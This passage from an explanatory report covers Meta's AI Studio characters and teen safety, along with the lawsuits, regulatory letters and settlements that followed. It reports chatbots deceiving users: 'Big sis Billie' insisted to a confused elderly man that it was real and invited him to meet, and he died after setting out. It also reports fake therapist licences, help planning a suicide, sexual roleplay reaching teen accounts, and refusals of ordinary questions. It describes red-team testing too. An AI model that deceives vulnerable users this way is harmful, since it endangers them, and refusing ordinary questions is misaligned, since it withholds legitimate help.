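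### Childlike characters and teen accounts

The business magazine Fast Company raised the problem of childlike characters before the Wall Street Journal did. In February 2025, it criticised Meta's moderation of the many suggestive characters on AI Studio, including some that users had designed to be underage, according to Scribe Wilcox's essay about the tool, *How Dr Strange Entered My DMs*. Meta already knew of the risk, because its safety staff had asked it to stop characters from posing as minors.

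The most detailed tests after Meta's spring changes come from Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates technology for families. Its testers used teen accounts on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app. Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* covers the assistant, characters made by Meta and characters made by users, often without identifying which one produced a given answer. It also lists user-made characters among those teenagers could reach, which is hard to reconcile with the block 404 Media found in April.

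The organisation found Meta's filtering of sexual content for teen accounts "much better" than before the changes, but the filters didn't always block explicit roleplay. They also missed sexual situations described without explicit words, such as a teacher grooming a pupil. Some roleplay about drugs turned sexual. Characters also sent teen accounts sexualised pictures of themselves. The organisation's example is "Older bro Zach", a character made by Meta.

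By then, the problems went beyond the sexual roleplay that had made headlines. Testers got Meta AI to take part in planning a joint suicide, and a character gave weight-loss advice on a teen account after the user described being dangerously thin. Yet the chatbots often refused to answer ordinary questions about friendship or growing up. The organisation publishes no failure rates, so it is unclear how typical these answers were. Its representative Torney (2025) told a US Senate hearing in September that chatbots including Meta AI posed "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers.

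### "Big sis Billie"

The best-documented case of harm to an ordinary user involved an adult and a character that Meta had made. The character, "Big sis Billie," was a variant of one that Kendall Jenner had fronted in 2023, but with a different woman's face. In March 2025 it exchanged messages on Messenger with Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and recently become confused.

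The whole transcript is about a thousand words long. Wongbandue never asked for romantic roleplay, according to Horwitz, but the character told him it had feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. On 25 March he hurried out in the dark to catch a train, fell and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

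No user had written Billie's description, so no builder shares the blame. The chatbot was also within its rules when it claimed to be real and invited him, because the Standards allowed both. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found Billie still suggesting dates, this time at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

### Were the tests "manufactured"?

Meta dismissed the Wall Street Journal's tests as manipulative and unrepresentative. A spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who "spend hours manipulating our products".

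The reporters' chats are a poor basis for estimating how often sexual conversations happen, because the reporters were looking for failures, chose the scenarios and persisted when Meta AI refused. Even if half of their chats had turned sexual, the share of real teenagers' chats that do so could be far below 1%.

It is much weaker as a defence of the safeguards. Meta's staff had done similar tests, known as red-teaming, in which people attack a product to find its weaknesses. One employee wrote that the AI had broken its rules "within a few prompts" in multiple cases, even after the user had claimed to be 13. Some user-made characters brought up sex or romance without being manipulated. One opened the conversation with a joke about being "friends with benefits", and others tried to steer it towards sex.

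Meta has also used the method on its competitors. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI* describes how Meta sent rival chatbots thousands of prompts about crises, written from a minor's point of view, without telling the companies. Meta evidently thinks scripted conversations with invented children can reveal something useful about a chatbot.

Meta's product staff had tried to interest people in using its AI personas for holiday planning and homework help, but the Wall Street Journal's sources said people still used them mainly for companionship, often with romantic overtones. Wongbandue was an ordinary user, and his first message to Billie was just the letter "T".

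Tests like these can show that a safeguard fails, how much effort it takes to get past it, and whether a later fix works. To estimate how many teenagers were affected, researchers would need a random sample of real conversations, which Meta holds. Even a low rate could mean many children. In a hypothetical month when five million teenagers used a chatbot and one in a thousand ended up in sexual roleplay, that would be 5,000 children.

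## What did authorities and Meta do about these chatbots?

When a therapist character invents a licence number, Meta's model has generated the reply from a short description that the builder wrote. It is still unclear under US law whether the builder or Meta is responsible for the false claim.

### Hosting or producing

Section 230 generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts, but not for their own material. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of that information. The question for AI Studio is therefore whether Meta at least partly creates what a character says.

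In 2008 a federal appeals court divided this kind of responsibility in a case against Roommates.com, a flat-sharing site accused of housing discrimination. The site lost its protection for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it made users answer, but kept it for an open box where they could write anything. AI Studio's description field resembles the open box. A character's replies have no real equivalent on Roommates.com, because no user wrote them. Meta could argue that its model is a neutral tool that carries out the builder's instructions, which is more convincing when the builder asked for the offending behaviour.

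Evelyn Douek distinguishes between hosting troubling content and producing it, but Horwitz (2025), in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*, quotes her as saying, "Legally we don't have the answers yet." A single chat can involve both hosting and producing. With the schoolgirl persona, for example, Meta hosted a user's idea for a character and produced the character's side of the conversation.

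MacCarthy (2025) proposes in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* that a company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that a human would be liable for giving. This rule would be simple to apply to Meta AI, MacCarthy's own example, because it has no outside builder. If a user made the chatbot, a court would still have to decide whether that user shares the liability.

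### The Garcia ruling

The best-known ruling on a similar product concerns Character.AI, not Meta. Megan Garcia sued its owner, Character Technologies, the company's founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months in romantic conversations with chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim.

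The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video game characters, which courts protect, but had not explained why words "strung together" by a language model express anything.

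They also argued that Character.AI was a service, so the rules on defective products did not apply. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged design faults included failing to confirm users' ages and offering no way to exclude indecent content. If other courts follow this approach, a plaintiff suing Meta could have a better chance by challenging the age checks that let a child reach a romantic character than by challenging particular lines in the chat.

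Garcia's complaint also alleged that user-made characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, even though the builder's text influences them. Conway repeated that allegation without deciding whether it was true.

A claim under Florida's law against deceptive business practices also survived, partly because the characters insisted they were real people. However, Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that her son believed the therapist characters were licensed. Someone suing Meta over a license number like LP94372 might also have to show that a user believed it and was harmed as a result, which a reporter's test can't show.

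The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. The free-speech organisation FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory" and explains that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. The parties agreed to settle on confidential terms in January 2026, before any higher court had reviewed the ruling. The case also left the Section 230 question open. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* predicted that the decision would encourage more lawsuits, but warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope.

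Character Technologies has since entered bankruptcy. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general asked for safeguards in any sale of the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They noted that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could reverse the restrictions.

### Letters and demands in 2025

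Officials first sent Meta letters that it was free to ignore. On 27 May 2025, the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) and colleagues from 27 other states wrote to Meta about the Wall Street Journal's tests. They asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow sexual roleplay, whether minors could still access it, and whether Meta would stop it. They requested answers by 10 June but cited no power to compel a reply.

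Their letter also mixed up Meta's products. It treated user-made characters, including the schoolgirl, as personas of the general assistant and asked only about "Meta AI". Meta could have answered accurately about the assistant without addressing AI Studio.

The four senators who wrote to Meta on 6 June, Cory Booker, Alex Padilla, Peter Welch and Adam Schiff, did ask about AI Studio. They urged Meta to investigate the false therapists and limit the deception. According to the Office of Senator Cory Booker, they also asked who would own and profit from the intimate thoughts people shared with the characters, and what safety tests Meta had run before release. Individual senators can't issue subpoenas, so this too was only a request. The letter probably did not prompt the scripted denial, because 404 Media found it already in use that day.

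Reuters' report on the Content Risk Standards led to stronger measures. On 15 August, the day after it appeared, Senator Josh Hawley announced an inquiry by the Senate subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which he chaired. He demanded the drafts and final versions of the Standards and the names of those responsible. Congress can issue subpoenas in such inquiries. The subcommittee held a public hearing on chatbots and children in September.

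On 18 August, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sent Meta and Character Technologies civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over information before any lawsuit and which recipients can't simply ignore. Paxton was investigating whether AI Studio and Character.AI had broken Texas consumer-protection law by presenting chatbots as mental health tools and misleading users about privacy. Of the official actions, this one most closely matched the problems with the therapist characters.

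A week later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and about a dozen other AI companies. They condemned the rules that Reuters had uncovered and warned, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." The warning carried weight because the attorneys general could sue under their own states' laws, though they did not demand any documents in the letter.

The Federal Trade Commission followed on 11 September by ordering seven companies, including Meta and Instagram, to explain how they develop and approve characters, make money from engagement and enforce age limits, among other things. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions for a study even when it does not suspect a particular violation. The answers could fill gaps in the public record, such as how many characters Meta's review rejected. But a 6(b) study normally ends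 in a report, and the commission would need to bring a separate case to punish anyone.

Neither the Texas investigation nor the federal study appears to have produced a published finding about AI Studio so far.

### Judgments, a settlement and new laws

The large payments of 2026 came from cases about social media in general. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) reports that in August, the judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. Chatbots were only a small part of that case.

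On 26 August, Meta (2026) announced an agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta would pay about $18 billion over ten years, although roughly $5.3 billion of that depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making matching payments. Subject to court approval, the agreement would limit teenagers in the participating places to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and block their access between midnight and 6 am, among other protections.

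None of the terms Meta listed mentions AI characters or chatbots. Some could still affect them, particularly the promise of better technology for spotting teenagers who give an adult birth date. But the daily limit and the night block exclude direct messages, so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. People also chatted with AI Studio characters through messaging, and Meta's summary doesn't make clear whether the exclusion would cover those chats.

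Two months later, nearly every state attorney general urged Congress to pass stronger protections for minors online, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

States have also begun suing over what chatbots say, but not yet over AI Studio. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the suit as an extension of the states' scrutiny from social media to AI. Mills reports that Texas filed its own suit against OpenAI later that month. ChatGPT is a general assistant with no outside builder, so even a clear ruling in these cases could leave open how to divide responsibility for a user-made character between Meta and the user who built it.

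Legislators can avoid part of that problem by placing duties directly on the company, as two California laws have done since 1 January 2026. Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise. It also requires precautions against sexually explicit material for users the operator knows are minors, and lets injured people sue. Assembly Bill 489 forbids AI products from implying that they hold a health-care licence, as the therapist characters did. Under such rules a state would not have to prove who invented a licence number, though a company might still invoke Section 230. California and New York both passed further child-safety laws on AI in October 2026, according to Mills.

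### Which characters could teenagers use?

Meta restricted teenagers' access to the characters in stages, while adults could use them throughout. The table covers accounts that Meta treated as belonging to teenagers.

| Date | Change | What teenagers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Zuckerberg reportedly approved a ban on user-made characters | Meta AI and Meta's own characters, if Meta enforced the ban |
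| 29 April 2025 | 404 Media found the AI Studio page blocked | Meta AI and at least some characters |
| Late August 2025 | Meta announced interim limits | Meta AI and a small selection of characters |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta announced parental controls for the following year | No immediate change |
| 23 January 2026 | Meta announced a worldwide pause, to start within weeks | Meta AI only |

The early restrictions had gaps. The reported ban of 2024 covered only user-made characters, so teenagers could still use the ones Meta had made, such as "Older bro Zach". In April, 404 Media found an error message on the page for creating and discovering characters, but the reporter did not test every other route, such as a chat a teenager had already started. A route that still worked might explain why Common Sense Media still listed user-made characters among the ones teenagers could reach. In August,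 Common Sense Media (2025) recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI at all.

Late that month, Meta promised, among other changes, to stop its chatbots from engaging in sexual roleplay with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. By October, it had also restricted teenagers to a "limited group" of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, according to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), by Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer.

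Mosseri and Wang also announced that parents would be able to block individual characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, and see the topics their children discussed. Meta planned to introduce these controls early in 2026, starting with Instagram. Instead, it paused teenagers' access to all characters. The pause applied to anyone who had given a teenage birth date and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction software classified as teenagers.

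Meta explained that it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. This justifies not building controls for the old characters, but it doesn't explain why teenagers had to lose access in the meantime to characters that Meta had described as age-appropriate three months earlier. The timing makes legal pressure a plausible motive but doesn't prove it. AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, noted that the announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children. Three days after the announcement, the internal messages in the New Mexico case became public.

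Diallo (2026), in *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*, reports that the planned teen version would also be limited to education, sport and hobbies. There is no sign that Meta has released it. In April 2026 a company spokesperson confirmed that characters were still unavailable to teenagers, according to Gülen (2026), in *Meta’s new parental dashboard tracks teen AI interaction themes*. Gülen also writes that parents had already gained the ability to block characters. This is probably a misreading of the October plan, since Meta was still promising those controls when it announced the pause.

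The parental tools Meta did release cover its general assistant. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can see which topics the teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). They see categories such as "mental health" but not the conversations, so they can't tell whether the answers were good. Josh Golin, head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, objected that this makes parents do the monitoring when Meta should be making safer products. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended the tool to its separate Meta AI app in October 2026. It doesn't mention the characters returning.

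The terms Meta published for its August settlement don't require the pause to continue. Meta presented the pause as temporary and could end it when the new characters are ready. Similarly, a buyer of Character.AI could lift that company's restrictions.

### The end of character creation

On 10 August 2026, Meta added a note to its 2024 AI Studio launch announcement, saying that people could no longer create AI characters or edit existing ones. Meta said existing characters and chats would stay active and that it was upgrading them to its "latest model infrastructure".

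Meta said it was stopping the creation of new characters to focus its AI work on new products powered by Muse Spark, the proprietary model it had released in April. It did not mention therapists, celebrities, romantic roleplay or any investigation. This explanation is believable, because AI Studio had launched on Llama, the model family that Muse Spark was replacing at the centre of Meta's plans. The decision also left existing characters running, which would be an odd response to the scandals. Legal risk may still have influenced the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

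The notice does not name the model that existing characters will run on, so "latest model infrastructure" may or may not mean Muse Spark. It also refers only to AI characters, so it is unclear what will happen to creator AIs.

The change removed most of builders' control over their characters. The owner of a therapist character can no longer instruct it to admit to being an AI, or correct a description that encourages false claims. But Meta can change how the character talks by replacing the underlying model. A new model might follow the old description more closely or refuse more requests, so results from 2025 may not hold for the same character now. Meta will also find it harder to blame a builder for what a character says after the upgrade, because the builder can no longer edit its instructions.
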